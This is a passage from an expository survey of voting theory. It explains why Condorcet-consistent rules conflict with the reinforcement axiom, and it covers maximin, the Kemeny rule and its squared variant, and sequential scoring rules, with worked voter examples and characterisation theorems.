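| Reinforcement | 8 voters | The same rule |
| Reinforcement, anonymity and neutrality | 5 voters | Black's rule, leximin, stable voting |

Five voters are enough to show the conflict. Suppose two voters report *abc* and *bac*. If *c* won, then by reinforcement it would also have to win when a *cab* voter joins, but *a* is the Condorcet winner among those three voters. So *c* loses, and by symmetry *a* and *b* tie. Three more voters then report the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, in which all three candidates tie. By reinforcement *a* and *b* tie among the five voters, but *a* beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so Condorcet's principle requires *a* to win alone. Since *a* and *b* also have the same rank counts (two first places, two second and one third), no scoring rule can elect *a*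 alone, with or without tie-breaks.

Reinforcement and Condorcet's principle are compatible when there are at most four voters. Brandt notes that, in this case, the scoring rule with 3, 1 and 0 points always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. The rule also satisfies reinforcement, as every scoring rule does.

For anonymous rules, there is a proof by hand that uses eight voters, of whom one reports *abc*, one *bca*, three *acb* and three *cab*. We can assume that *a* is a winner of the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, renaming the alternatives if necessary. If we remove this cycle from the eight, *a* is the Condorcet winner of the remaining five, so *a* must win among the eight.

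The same eight voters can be split differently, into *abc*, *acb*, *cab*, *cab* and *acb*, *acb*, *bca*, *cab*. Adding the cycle to either half makes *c* the Condorcet winner of the seven voters, so *a* cannot win in either half. Adding a *bac* voter instead makes *a* the Condorcet winner of the five, so *b* cannot win either. Therefore *c* is the only winner in each half and, by reinforcement, among all eight, which contradicts the first calculation.

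Without anonymity, the winner of a cycle may depend on which voters hold which ranking, so the argument splits into a great many cases. Brandt, Dong and Peters used a *SAT solver* to check these. This is a program that either finds values for a set of yes-or-no variables that meet every given logical condition, or proves that no such values exist. Here each variable stands for a statement such as "*a* wins at this profile", and the conditions express Condorcet's principle and reinforcement.

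If each of eight voters can abstain or report one of six rankings, there are $7^8$ profiles, more than five million. The search used only those obtained by permuting voters and alternatives in the profiles from the manual proof. The solver proved that no rule meets all the conditions. Even the smallest contradictory sets of conditions that the researchers extracted involve hundreds or thousands of profiles, and no human-readable proof of this result is known.

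Below the bounds, the rules that avoid the conflict are mostly relatives of *maximin*, the method Condorcet proposed for three alternatives. It elects the alternative whose worst majority margin is highest. If four voters report *abc*, three *bca* and two *cab*, then *a* beats *b* by 3, *b* beats *c* by 5 and *c* beats *a* by 1. The worst margins are −1 for *a*, −3 for *b* and −5 for *c*, so *a* wins. For three alternatives, many other Condorcet rules give the same winners, including the Kemeny rule.

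Maximin already violates reinforcement with four voters. If an *acb* voter joins the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, reinforcement requires *a* to win alone, since all three alternatives tie in the cycle. But *a* and *c* both have a worst margin of zero, so maximin elects both. *Leximin* breaks such ties by the second-worst margin, which elects *a* here. *Black's rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Leximin, Black's rule and stable voting, another refinement of maximin, are the only Condorcet rules in the study's long list that satisfy reinforcement for up to four voters.

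The rule that satisfies both principles for up to seven voters is maximin with an unusual tie-break. For example, a *bac* ballot gives *b* 18 points, while a *bca* ballot gives it only 7. These numbers come from a computer search, and the rule isn't neutral. It shows that the bound of eight is exact, but it isn't a practical rule for elections.

### The argument over two agreeing districts

A candidate who wins both the north and the south of a city but loses the city as a whole has an obvious grievance. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, call this the classic story behind the reinforcement axiom. They consider the grievance more serious if the split follows a real division, such as geography or education, than if it has no significance beyond producing the paradox.

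They also object on practical grounds that, because instant-runoff voting violates reinforcement, a central office needs the full rankings from every precinct, whereas for plurality it needs only totals. This objection is weaker against Condorcet rules, since maximin and many others use only the majority margins, which add up across precincts just as points do.

The reply in defence of Condorcet's principle is that two groups can agree on the winner and disagree about everything else, as Young and Levenglick also point out. In the nine-voter example, this disagreement decides the result. Four of the six voters in group one prefer *b* to *a*, but *b*'s 4 to 2 defeat by *c* counts against it there. Everyone in group two ranks *c* last, so adding their three votes gives *b* a 5 to 4 win over *c*. *b* also beats *a* in the combined vote, because its two-vote lead over *a* in group one is larger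 than *a*'s one-vote lead in group two.

A supporter of scoring rules can answer that group one is balanced, so it gives no more reason to elect *b* than *a*, and group two should settle the matter. Every scoring rule treats the cycle as a tie, because each alternative holds each place equally often. A supporter of Condorcet's principle sees the cycle as three real majorities, any of which may matter once other voters have weakened the rest. The objection to treating it as a tie is that five of the nine voters prefer *b* to *a*.

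The conflict arises even without counting a three-way tie as a win for *a*. Suppose the first district has four *acb*, three *cba* and three *bac* voters, and the second has three *abc* and two *bac*. Maximin elects *a* alone in the first district, where *a* loses to *b* by 2 while *b* and *c* each lose a comparison by 4. In the second district *a* is the Condorcet winner. Among all fifteen voters, however, *b* beats both *a* and *c* by 8 to 7. A defender of Condorcet's principle therefore has to say that winning both districts outright is not enough for *a* to win overall.

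Brandt, Dong and Peters find reinforcement particularly compelling in cases like these, where one of the two groups has a Condorcet winner. The new voters then agree, in Condorcet's sense, that the existing winner is the strongest candidate. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, doubt that reinforcement is plausible at all. An example seems unlikely to settle this disagreement, because each side will interpret it according to its view of cycles. A third response is to change the kind of outcome. Reinforcement and Condorcet's principle are compatible when the outcome is a whole ranking, under the Kemeny rule, or a lottery over alternatives.

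### How often it happens

By the theorem, every Condorcet rule violates reinforcement in some cases. In *Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?*, Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou (2012) studied how often this happens under two standard models of random voters. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks a ranking at random, independently of the others. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, each possible list of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely, which makes lopsided electorates much more common.

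In their simulations, every Condorcet rule they tried violated reinforcement rarely, and maximin did so least often. A 2020 thesis by Sophie Heilmaier, cited in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, gives an exact figure for three alternatives. As the number of voters goes to infinity, maximin violates reinforcement in 0.37% of pairs of anonymous profiles with the same winners. Black's rule and plurality with a runoff violate it more often.

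Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman used a *spatial model* instead, in which voters prefer candidates whose positions are closer to their own. They argue that it describes real three-candidate elections best. They counted many kinds of paradox together and found that Black's rule and Nanson's rule did better than most others, especially with few voters. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes alternatives whose Borda score is not above average.

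All these percentages come from drawing two electorates and merging them. McCune and Wilson instead start from a single electorate and ask whether *any* division of it produces the paradox. This makes the paradox far easier to find, because a large electorate can be divided in an enormous number of ways and only one of them has to produce it. They conclude that instant-runoff voting is highly susceptible to the paradox in three-candidate elections.

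One of their cases is a 2022 Alaska Senate election in which Cathy Giessel beat Roger Holland by 7,883 votes to 5,953 in the final round. One can divide the ballots so that Holland wins both parts, or so that Roselynn Cacy, who had the fewest first-place votes, wins both. Nobody knows whether either division matches a real difference between the voters. The percentages for maximin and the results for instant runoff therefore measure different things, and one can't use them to compare the two rules. *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* (Courtin et al., 2010) had already shown that every rule in the runoff family can violate the axiom, and had estimated by simulation how often this happens.

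The paradox's rarity helps defend Condorcet's principle only against the objection that the paradox will cause trouble in practice. Someone who thinks a rule should never overturn a choice that two districts agree on will object whether it does so once in 270 cases or once in ten.

### What Condorcet's defenders can keep

Giving up reinforcement does not mean accepting any behaviour at all when voters join. Holliday and Pacuit use three weaker conditions:

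- *Homogeneity:* doubling the electorate does not make a winner lose. This is weaker than the form in the first section.
- *Block preservation:* adding one voter for each possible ranking does not make a winner lose.
- *Positive involvement:* adding a voter who ranks a winner first does not make it lose.

For an anonymous, neutral and faithful rule, each of these conditions is a special case of reinforcement. In the first, the added group is a copy of the electorate. In the second, its votes leave all the alternatives tied. In the third, it is a single voter, whose first choice wins when no one else votes.

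Maximin satisfies positive involvement because a new voter who ranks *a* first raises all of *a*'s margins by one. So *a*'s worst margin rises by one, and no other alternative's worst margin can rise by more.

The nine-voter example does not conflict with this. When the two *abc* voters join the tied first group, *a* remains a winner under maximin, as positive involvement requires, but ties with *b*. The last voter, who reports *bac*, then breaks the tie in favour of *b*. Reinforcement treats the three new voters as a single group that supports *a*, whereas positive involvement applies to each voter separately.

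Many Condorcet rules violate even this condition. Baldwin's rule, which eliminates Borda losers, produces a three-way tie in group one. If a *cab* voter joins, *b* has the lowest score and drops out, and *a* then beats *c* by 4 to 3, so *c* is no longer a winner even though the new voter ranks it first.

*Participation*, a stronger demand, requires that no voter ever get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. A violation is called a *no-show paradox*. Scoring rules with points in the natural order and a fixed tie-break avoid it, because a voter who prefers *x* to *y* never reduces *x*'s lead over *y* by voting. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, every Condorcet rule that always elects a single winner has a no-show paradox. His proof uses 25 voters. Later work reduced the number to 12 and showed that 11 are not enough.

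With three alternatives, however, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation. This makes three-candidate elections the natural place to defend Condorcet's principle.

### Why maximin

Positive involvement alone comes close to singling out maximin. We can apply any Condorcet rule that satisfies the axiom to the earlier profile, in which *a* beats *b* by 3, *b* beats *c* by 5 and *c* beats *a* by 1.

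If *c* won, it would still have to win after four *cba* voters joined. But *b* would then beat both *a* and *c* by 1, making *b* the Condorcet winner. If *b* won, it would still have to win after two *bac* voters joined, but *a* would then beat both *b* and *c* by 1, making *a* the Condorcet winner. So only *a* can win, as under maximin. The same argument excludes any alternative that loses to a rival by more than that rival loses to anyone.

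It does not cover every cycle. If *a* beats *b* by 5, *b* beats *c* by 3 and *c* beats *a* by 1, then *c*'s defeat is smaller than *b*'s, and *c* is not ruled out. Brandt, Dong and Peters rule it out with *optimist participation*, a version of participation for rules that allow ties. It requires that when a voter joins, their favorite among the winners is at least as good for them as it would have been had they stayed away. Suppose *c* won in this example. Doubling the electorate would keep *c* a winner and make the margins 10, 6 and 2. If three *bca* voters then join, the margins become 7, 9 and 5, which is a cycle of the earlier kind, so *a* wins alone. The three new voters rank *a* last, and *c* would have been a winner without them, so the rule violates optimist participation.

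They prove that, with three alternatives, every homogeneous Condorcet rule that satisfies optimist participation elects only maximin winners. When maximin produces a tie, the rule may elect only some of the tied alternatives. If the rule is also continuous, it must be maximin itself.

Continuity rules out tie-breaks here, as it does in Young's theorem on scoring rules. Leximin, for example, elects *a* alone when the four voters are *acb*, *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. However many copies of these voters there are, adding one *cab* voter makes *c* the Condorcet winner, so leximin violates continuity. Under maximin, *a* and *c* are already tied and the extra voter only breaks the tie, which continuity allows. But reinforcement requires *a* alone at the four-voter profile, so a Condorcet rule can satisfy either continuity or reinforcement there, but not both.

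Holliday and Pacuit derive maximin from axioms like those in May's theorem. They assume anonymity, neutrality and a weak form of May's responsiveness, under which a winner becomes the only winner if a voter moves it from last place to first. They also assume the three conditions on joining voters, along with *near immunity to spoilers*, which applies when *a* wins alone without *b* running and beats *b* head to head. In that case, *b*'s entry may make *a* lose only if *b* itself wins. With three alternatives, any rule that satisfies all these axioms elects only maximin winners.

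Here Condorcet's principle is derived, partly from a concern about spoilers, rather than assumed. Suppose *c* is the Condorcet winner but *a* also wins. If we copy the electorate four times, add one voter for each ranking, and switch one *cba* voter to *acb*, responsiveness makes *a* the only winner. But *c* still beats both rivals head to head, so it would win alone if *b* left. Since *c* beats *b* and *b* is not a winner, *b*'s presence should not make *c* lose, yet *c* does lose, which is a contradiction.

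The case for maximin weakens with a fourth alternative. Suppose 50 of 99 voters rank *d* last and 49 rank it first. On the other three alternatives, the voters split equally among the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. Then *d* loses to each of the others by one vote, while *a*, *b* and *c* each lose to one of the others by 33 votes. Maximin elects *d*, even though a majority ranks it last. Brandt, Dong and Peters limit their recommendation to three alternatives, partly for this reason.

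### A different rule called maximin

*A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting* (Congar and Merlin, 2009) uses the name "maximin" for a rule that ignores majorities and ranks alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them. If 99 voters report *abc* and one reports *bca*, the rule puts *b* first, because one voter ranks *a* last and nobody ranks *b* below second. This is not a Condorcet rule, but it shows what can happen when one weakens reinforcement in a different way.

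Congar and Merlin's *weak separability* is the pairwise form of reinforcement, except that it doesn't cover cases where one electorate ranks *x* above *y* and the other ties them. Their rule would violate the axiom without this exception. It ties *a* and *b* when the voters are *abc* and *bac*, and still ties them when another *abc* voter joins, though it ranks *a* above *b* for that voter alone.

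With four or more alternatives, this is the only social welfare function that satisfies weak separability, neutrality, the Pareto principle, *top invariance* and *duplication*. Top invariance means that how *x* compares with other alternatives does not change when voters rearrange the alternatives they rank above *x*. Duplication means that a new voter has no effect if somebody has already cast the same ballot.

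Congar and Merlin defend duplication for cases where the aim is a compromise, or where the "voters" are criteria or expert opinions whose number matters less than their variety. In an election the assumption is drastic, because one *bca* voter is enough to replace *a* with *b* as the winner, however many *abc* voters there are. The rule therefore violates continuity even where the large electorate is unanimous.

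## Reinforcement for whole rankings: the Kemeny rule and its rivals, 1978 to 2026

Young and Levenglick proved that no Condorcet rule satisfies reinforcement for winners. In the same paper, they showed that when the outcome is a whole ranking, the Condorcet principle and reinforcement are compatible, and only one rule satisfies both along with neutrality. The mathematician John Kemeny had proposed that rule in 1959.

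### The Kemeny rule

The *swap distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives that they put in opposite order. It is 1 between *abc* and *acb*, and 3 between *abc* and *cba*. The *Kemeny rule* is the social preference function that selects the rankings with the smallest total swap distance to the ballots.

In the earlier example of nine voters, four report *abc*, three *bca* and two *cab*. Majorities prefer *a* to *b* by 6 to 3, *b* to *c* by 7 to 2 and *c* to *a* by 5 to 4. The table shows how many voters disagree with each possible ranking about each pair.

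| Ranking | *a* and *b* | *b* and *c* | *a* and *c* | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| *bca* | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| *bac* | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| *cab* | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| *acb* | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| *cba* | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |

The rule selects *abc*, which overrides only the narrowest of the three majorities. Equivalently, the rule adds the margins of each higher alternative over each lower one and chooses the ranking with the largest sum, so the margins alone determine the result. For *abc*, the sum is 3 + 5 − 1 = 7.

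There is also a statistical argument for the Kemeny rule. Suppose a correct ranking exists, and each swap separating a ballot from it makes that ballot less likely by a constant factor. The probability of the whole profile then depends only on the total swap distance, so the Kemeny ranking is the one that makes the observed ballots most probable.

### Agreeing on a winner and agreeing on a ranking

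The Kemeny rule satisfies reinforcement for the same reason plurality does. Each ballot gives every possible ranking a number of penalty points, and when two electorates are combined, each ranking's penalties are added together.

The Kemeny rule also puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. The example with fifteen voters, in which *a* won both districts but lost when they were combined, shows how the rule can do this and still satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings.

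| | Ballots | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First district | 4 *acb*, 3 *cba*, 3 *bac* | *acb* |
| Second district | 3 *abc*, 2 *bac* | *abc* |
| Together | 4 *acb*, 3 *cba*, 5 *bac*, 3 *abc* | *bac* |

Both districts rank *a* first but order *b* and *c* differently. They share no winning ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply, and the rule can put the Condorcet winner *b* first in the combined ranking.

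A supporter of *a* may feel that the axiom fails to apply just when it is needed. If the election only has to produce a winner, the Kemeny rule is one more Condorcet rule that can overturn the choice of two agreeing districts. The defence is stronger when people will use the whole ranking. A hiring committee, for example, often ranks its applicants because it does not know who will accept the job, so *acb* and *abc* are different decisions for that committee.

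Reinforcement for rankings usually constrains a rule less than reinforcement for winners, but Young and Levenglick point out that it is not strictly weaker. Suppose a rule for three alternatives puts the Borda winner first, then orders the other two by majority if the number of voters is odd and against the majority if it is even. Its winners satisfy reinforcement because Borda's do, but its rankings don't, since one voter with the ranking *abc* produces *abc* and two such voters together produce *acb*.

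### Young and Levenglick's theorem

Their Condorcet condition concerns neighbours. Suppose that a winning ranking puts *x* immediately above *y*. Then

- no majority prefers *y* to *x*, and
- if the voters are evenly split between *x* and *y*, the ranking with *x* and *y* exchanged also wins.

The Kemeny rule meets the condition because swapping two adjacent alternatives in a ranking leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the total distance changes by exactly the majority margin between the two. Any rule that meets the condition ranks a Condorcet winner first, because any alternative ranked directly above the Condorcet winner would lose to it by a majority.

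By the theorem, the Kemeny rule is the only social preference function that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement and the Condorcet condition. No two of the three are enough. Ranking by Borda scores satisfies neutrality and reinforcement. *Slater's rule*, which selects the rankings that override the fewest majorities, whatever their size, satisfies neutrality and the Condorcet condition. It returns *abc*, *bca* and *cab* for the nine voters, so by the theorem it must violate reinforcement. Dropping neutrality allows a rule that counts disagreements about *a* and *c* four times. The margin of *c* over *a* then counts as 4 rather than 1, and *bca* beats *abc* by 6 to 4.

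For three alternatives the proof is short.

1. *Only the margins matter.* If every margin is zero, any two neighbours in a winning ranking can change places, so all rankings win. As in Young's proof for Borda's rule, reinforcement then implies that two profiles with the same margins have the same outcome.
2. *One non-zero margin.* Suppose that *a* has a positive margin over *b* and all other margins are zero. Then *c* can move freely, and *b* can never be directly above *a*. The winning rankings are exactly those with *a* above *b*.
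3. *A cycle.* Suppose that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, all by the same margin. The Condorcet condition excludes *acb*, *cba* and *bac*, each of which puts an alternative directly below one that it beats. Rotating the names leaves the margins unchanged, so by neutrality *abc*, *bca* and *cab* all win.
4. *Everything else.* Any margins for which *abc* is a Kemeny ranking are a sum of pieces of these two kinds, with *abc* among the winners at each piece. By reinforcement the winners at the sum are the rankings that win at every piece. The Kemeny rule has the same winners at each piece and also satisfies reinforcement, so the two rules agree.

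The nine voters' margins, for instance, split into three parts: one copy of the cycle, a margin of 2 for *a* over *b*, and a margin of 4 for *b* over *c*. The ranking *abc* is the only one that wins in all three parts.

With more alternatives, step 4 would need a complete list of the pieces, and Young and Levenglick noted that nobody had one. They instead treated each ranking as a corner of a many-sided solid, on which the Kemeny score is a linear function. They showed that the border between the regions of two *neighbouring* corners must lie where their Kemeny scores are equal. In linear programming, a corner that scores at least as high as all its neighbours scores at least as high as every corner, so every winner is a Kemeny ranking. Finally, they moved from neighbour to neighbour among tied Kemeny rankings to show that all of them win.

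They proved a stronger result, which assumes only that an alternative can move freely when it ties with *every* other alternative. Under this assumption, the only rules that satisfy neutrality and reinforcement are the Kemeny rule, its exact reverse, and the rule that always returns all rankings.

The theorem does not need continuity, because the clause about even splits already excludes tie-breaks. If one voter reports *abc* and another *bca*, the Kemeny rankings are *abc*, *bac* and *bca*, with *a* anywhere and *b* above *c*. Suppose we break such ties by choosing the ranking that best fits the Borda scores, which here is *bac*. This composite rule is neutral, satisfies reinforcement and always puts a Condorcet winner first, violating only the clause about even splits. The theorem therefore depends on the exact Condorcet condition, and Lederer notes that later authors, including one in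 a standard handbook, have often stated it with a condition that is too weak. Lederer also shows that one can replace the clause about even splits with continuity, anonymity and faithfulness.

### Deleting the top or the bottom

In 1988 Young replaced the Condorcet condition by one about removing alternatives. It goes by the name of *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or local IIA, and in its simplest form it has two halves:

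- *Top IIA:* if one deletes the first alternative of a winning ranking from all ballots, the rest of that ranking still wins.
- *Bottom IIA:* the same holds if one deletes the last alternative.

Repeatedly deleting alternatives from either end of a ranking can leave any block of consecutive alternatives, including a pair of neighbours. The order of two neighbours must therefore be a winning order when only those two are available.

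This leads back to the earlier theorem. With two alternatives, anonymity and neutrality produce a tie when the votes are equal. If *x* has more votes than *y*, we can set aside equal numbers of opposing voters, who tie, leaving only voters who prefer *x*. By faithfulness and reinforcement, *x* wins. So the rule is majority rule for two alternatives, and local IIA extends this to every pair of neighbours in a longer ranking. Young's version, like the one with Levenglick, has a clause about ties, which Lederer again replaces with continuity.

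The Kemeny ranking for the nine voters is *abc*. Deleting *c* leaves *a* above *b*, and deleting *a* leaves *b* above *c*, as the majority prefers in each case. But deleting *b* reverses the order of *a* and *c*, because *c* beats *a* by 5 to 4. Local IIA permits this reversal because *b* was ranked between them. Full IIA would forbid it, and Arrow's theorem would then apply.

### From Kemeny to Borda in one family

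The characterisations of scoring rules and the Kemeny rule share most of their axioms, although scoring rules depend on the places of alternatives in each voter's ranking and the Kemeny rule does not. Lederer's *bivariate scoring rules* explain the resemblance. Under such a rule, a voter who puts *x* in place $i$ and *y* in a lower place $j$ gives $s(i,j) \geq 0$ points to "*x* over *y*" and takes the same number from "*y* over *x*". A ranking's score is the sum of the points for all its pairs, and the ranking with the highest score wins.

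If every $s(i,j)$ is 1, this is the Kemeny rule. If $s(i,j) = s_i - s_j$ for some list of points, the total for *x* over *y* is the difference between their scores, so the best ranking lists the alternatives in order of score.

With three alternatives, suppose the gap between neighbouring places is worth 1 and the gap between first and third is worth $w$. The nine voters then give the following totals.

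| $w$ | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* | Winning rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kemeny) | 3 | 5 | 1 | *abc* |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −1 | *abc* |
| 2 (Borda) | 0 | 3 | −3 | *abc*, *bac* |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −7 | *bac* |

The cycle disappears once $w$ exceeds 1.25. The rule in the last row suits someone who thinks a preference spanning the whole ballot should count for more than two small ones, and it belongs to neither classical family.

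Lederer characterises the family by anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity, faithfulness and *local agenda consistency*. The last axiom requires the order of any block of neighbours in a winning ranking to remain a winning order when only the alternatives in that block are available. It resembles local IIA, but unavailable alternatives stay on the ballots, so a rule may still use the places that voters gave them. Continuity, as usual, excludes rules such as ranking by Borda scores and breaking ties by Kemeny distance.

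Two stronger assumptions then lead to the two ends of the table. The first is that removing *any* alternatives, not only those outside a block, must leave the order of the others unchanged. With one *abc*, one *bca* and one *cab* voter, "*a* over *b*", "*b* over *c*" and "*c* over *a*" each total $2 - w$. Unless $w = 2$, the three pairs considered alone form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all of them. The same argument for other places shows that only positional scoring rules remain.

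Suppose instead that the outcome may depend only on how voters rank the available alternatives. If only *a* and *b* are available, two voters with opposite preferences must produce a tie, however far apart *a* and *b* are on each ballot. Every gap therefore has the same weight, so $w = 1$ and only the Kemeny rule remains.

By Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more alternatives, only dictatorships satisfy both halves of Arrow's independence along with the Pareto principle. Choosing between Borda's rule and the Kemeny rule therefore means choosing which half to keep. The Kemeny rule is the only member of the family that always ranks a Condorcet winner first, so anyone who insists on that property would choose it.

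### The median and the mean

Kemeny had proposed two rules. The one now named after him selects a *median* ranking, and the other selects a *mean*, which minimises the sum of the *squared* swap distances. Young and Levenglick set the mean aside because it can fail to respect majorities. They also thought that Kemeny should have given axioms for how the rule behaves, which is what people care about, rather than for the distance between rankings.

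*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) returned to the mean and gave it its own axioms. In its main example, a user of a hotel website wants to sort hotels by a mixture of 60% price, 30% reviews and 10% location. The Kemeny rule always returns a ranking that has more than half of the weight, so it sorts by price alone, although the user presumably wanted the reviews to make some difference.

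They replace Condorcet's principle with *2-Rankings-Proportionality*, an axiom for profiles with only two different rankings. If these rankings disagree on $d$ pairs and have weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, the outcome must agree with the first on $\alpha d$ of those pairs and with the second on the rest, rounded to whole numbers. For example, if rankings of hotels by price and by review score disagree on ten pairs and price has a weight of 70%, the combined ranking should follow price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three.

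The Squared Kemeny rule does this because squares have their minimum at an average. A ranking that lies between the two, at distance $t$ from the first, has the cost

$$\alpha t^2 + (1-\alpha)(d-t)^2,$$

which is smallest at $t = (1-\alpha)d$.

Lederer and colleagues proved that no other social preference function satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and this axiom. The squares come out of the axiom in a pleasing way. Suppose that a rule charges each ballot a cost for each possible outcome, with no cost for the ballot's own ranking, and selects the cheapest outcome. Take two rankings $r$ and $r'$ that are one swap apart, and a ballot $v$ at distance $d$ from $r$ and $d-1$ from $r'$. Give $v$ the weight $1/(2d)$ and $r$ the remaining weight. The outcome should then be half a swap away from $r$, which rounds to zero or one, so $r$ and $r'$ tie. Setting their costs equal gives

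$$c(v, r) - c(v, r') = (2d-1)\, c(r, r').$$

The successive steps away from a ballot therefore add penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on, in units of the penalty for a single swap, and the first $d$ odd numbers add up to $d^2$. Another application of the axiom shows that all single swaps have the same penalty. Lederer and colleagues do not know whether the full theorem needs neutrality and continuity.

When the ballots lie on a line, the Kemeny rule returns their literal median and the Squared Kemeny rule their literal mean. For example, eleven rankings of five alternatives can run from *abcde* at position 0 to its reverse at position 10, each one swap from the next. If 30% of the weight is at each of positions 0, 2 and 10, and 10% is at position 4, the Kemeny rule returns position 2 and the Squared Kemeny rule returns position 4.

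For other profiles the guarantee is weaker. The distance from the outcome to a ranking with weight $\alpha$ is at most $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ times the largest possible distance. For a ranking with 80% of the weight, this bound still allows the outcome to disagree with it on half of all pairs, though exact calculations for six alternatives give a guarantee much closer to proportionality. The Kemeny rule always returns a ranking that has more than half the weight, but guarantees nothing to a ranking with less than half.

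### The conjecture of 2009

Under the Kemeny rule, its squared version, scoring rules and the rest of Lederer's family, each ballot gives a score to each possible outcome ranking, and the rankings with the highest total win. Vincent Conitzer, Matthew Rognlie and Lirong Xia introduced the general class of such rules in 2009 and conjectured that, among anonymous rules, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity characterise it. Such a characterisation would be the counterpart for rankings of Young's theorem on scoring rules.

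One direction is easy, since totals add up and a large enough electorate outweighs a small one. The difficulty in the other direction is to find the scores. As in Young's proof, each ranking wins on a convex cone of profiles, and a hyperplane separates any two cones. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ have scores, the equations of the three borders must fit together, because

$$(s_{r_1} - s_{r_2}) + (s_{r_2} - s_{r_3}) = s_{r_1} - s_{r_3}.$$

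In three or more dimensions, space can be cut into cones with flat borders whose equations cannot be made to fit together, so a proof would have to use neutrality to exclude such divisions. Young's proof shows that neutrality is strong enough to do this when the outcomes are winners. With rankings there are $m!$ outcomes rather than $m$, and renaming the $m$ alternatives places much weaker constraints on how those outcomes relate to one another.

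The statement was still a conjecture when Lederer and colleagues discussed it in April 2024. Each theorem above avoids the problem by adding an axiom that determines the borders directly.

### Building a ranking one place at a time

Many organisations produce rankings in a simpler way, by filling one position, removing that candidate from the ballots and repeating. *Instant runoff* fills the ranking from the bottom, each time choosing the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. *Sequential plurality* fills it from the top, choosing the candidate with the most first-place votes. Two more rules count last-place votes. *Veto runoff*, also called Coombs' rule, fills the ranking from the bottom with the candidate who has the most, and *sequential veto* fills it from the top with the candidate who has the fewest.

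Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* illustrates these rules with twelve voters, of whom five report *acb*, four *bca* and three *cba*. Sequential plurality returns *acb*, instant runoff returns *bac*, and both veto rules return *cba*, which is also the Kemeny ranking.

Lederer proved that these four rules, and all others that repeatedly pick the highest or lowest score, fail reinforcement. Niclas Boehmer, Robert Bredereck and Dominik Peters wrote in a 2023 conference paper that such rules satisfy it, and in the 2026 journal version that they do not, without explaining the change. Here is a small example of this failure for sequential plurality.

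| Electorate | Ballots | Winning rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 *abc*, 1 *bac* | *abc*, *bac* |
| Second | 2 *abc*, 2 *bca*, 1 *cba* | *abc*, *bca* |
| Together | 3 *abc*, 1 *bac*, 2 *bca*, 1 *cba* | *abc*, *bac* |

The ranking *abc* is the only one that wins in both electorates, so reinforcement requires it to be the only winner in the union. But *a* and *b* tie for first place in each electorate and therefore in the union, where choosing *b* first leads to *bac*, so *bac* wins too.

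Without ties this cannot happen. Lederer therefore defines *quasi-reinforcement*, which applies only when all the winning rankings of one electorate also win in the other:

$$\text{if } f(R) \subseteq f(R'), \text{ then } f(R + R') = f(R).$$

Sequential rules satisfy the axiom. Any ranking outside $f(R)$ can be compared with the ranking in $f(R)$ that agrees with it for the greatest number of places. At the first place where they differ, the second ranking's candidate has the best score in both electorates, while the first ranking's candidate falls short in $R$ and therefore in the union. The axiom coincides with reinforcement when either electorate has a single winning ranking, so in a large election it is only slightly weaker than reinforcement.

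The resulting theorems line up with a version of Young's. All the rules in the table also satisfy anonymity, neutrality and continuity.

| Rule | Reinforcement | Deleting candidates | Further axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Full | Top and bottom IIA | Faithfulness |
| Instant runoff | Quasi | Bottom IIA | Minority protection |
| Sequential plurality | Quasi | Top IIA | Faithfulness, prefix-stability |

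*Minority protection* means that a candidate whom more than $1/m$ of the voters rank first never comes last. Instant runoff satisfies it because the candidate with the fewest first places has at most the average share, $1/m$. *Prefix-stability* means that if a voter swaps two candidates whom they rank below everyone in the top part of a winning ranking, some winning ranking still begins with that part. The theorems for the two veto rules are mirror images of these.

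Lederer concludes that sequential rules have the same normative basis as the Kemeny rule and are serious alternatives to it. The change to reinforcement is slight, but losing half of local IIA is a significant loss. With the twelve voters, instant runoff returns *bac*. If *b* turns the job down, *a* is next in the ranking, but 7 of the 12 voters prefer *c* to *a*, and a new count without *b* would put *c* first. A hiring committee needs top IIA for this case. Bottom IIA suits other uses, such as ranking AI models by their results on several benchmarks, where adding a weak model should not reorder the strong ones.

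Minority protection also has a drawback. If three voters report *bca* and two report *abc*, instant runoff puts *c* last because nobody ranks it first, and *a* comes second although three of the five voters rank it last.

### Baldwin, Nanson and a rule in between

Eliminating candidates by Borda score instead of first-place votes ensures that a Condorcet winner is elected whenever one exists. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, extend their theorem on Baldwin's rule to a class of such rules. In each round, Baldwin's rule removes only the candidates with the lowest score, Nanson's rule removes all those with average or lower scores, and the *strict Nanson rule* removes those with below-average scores.

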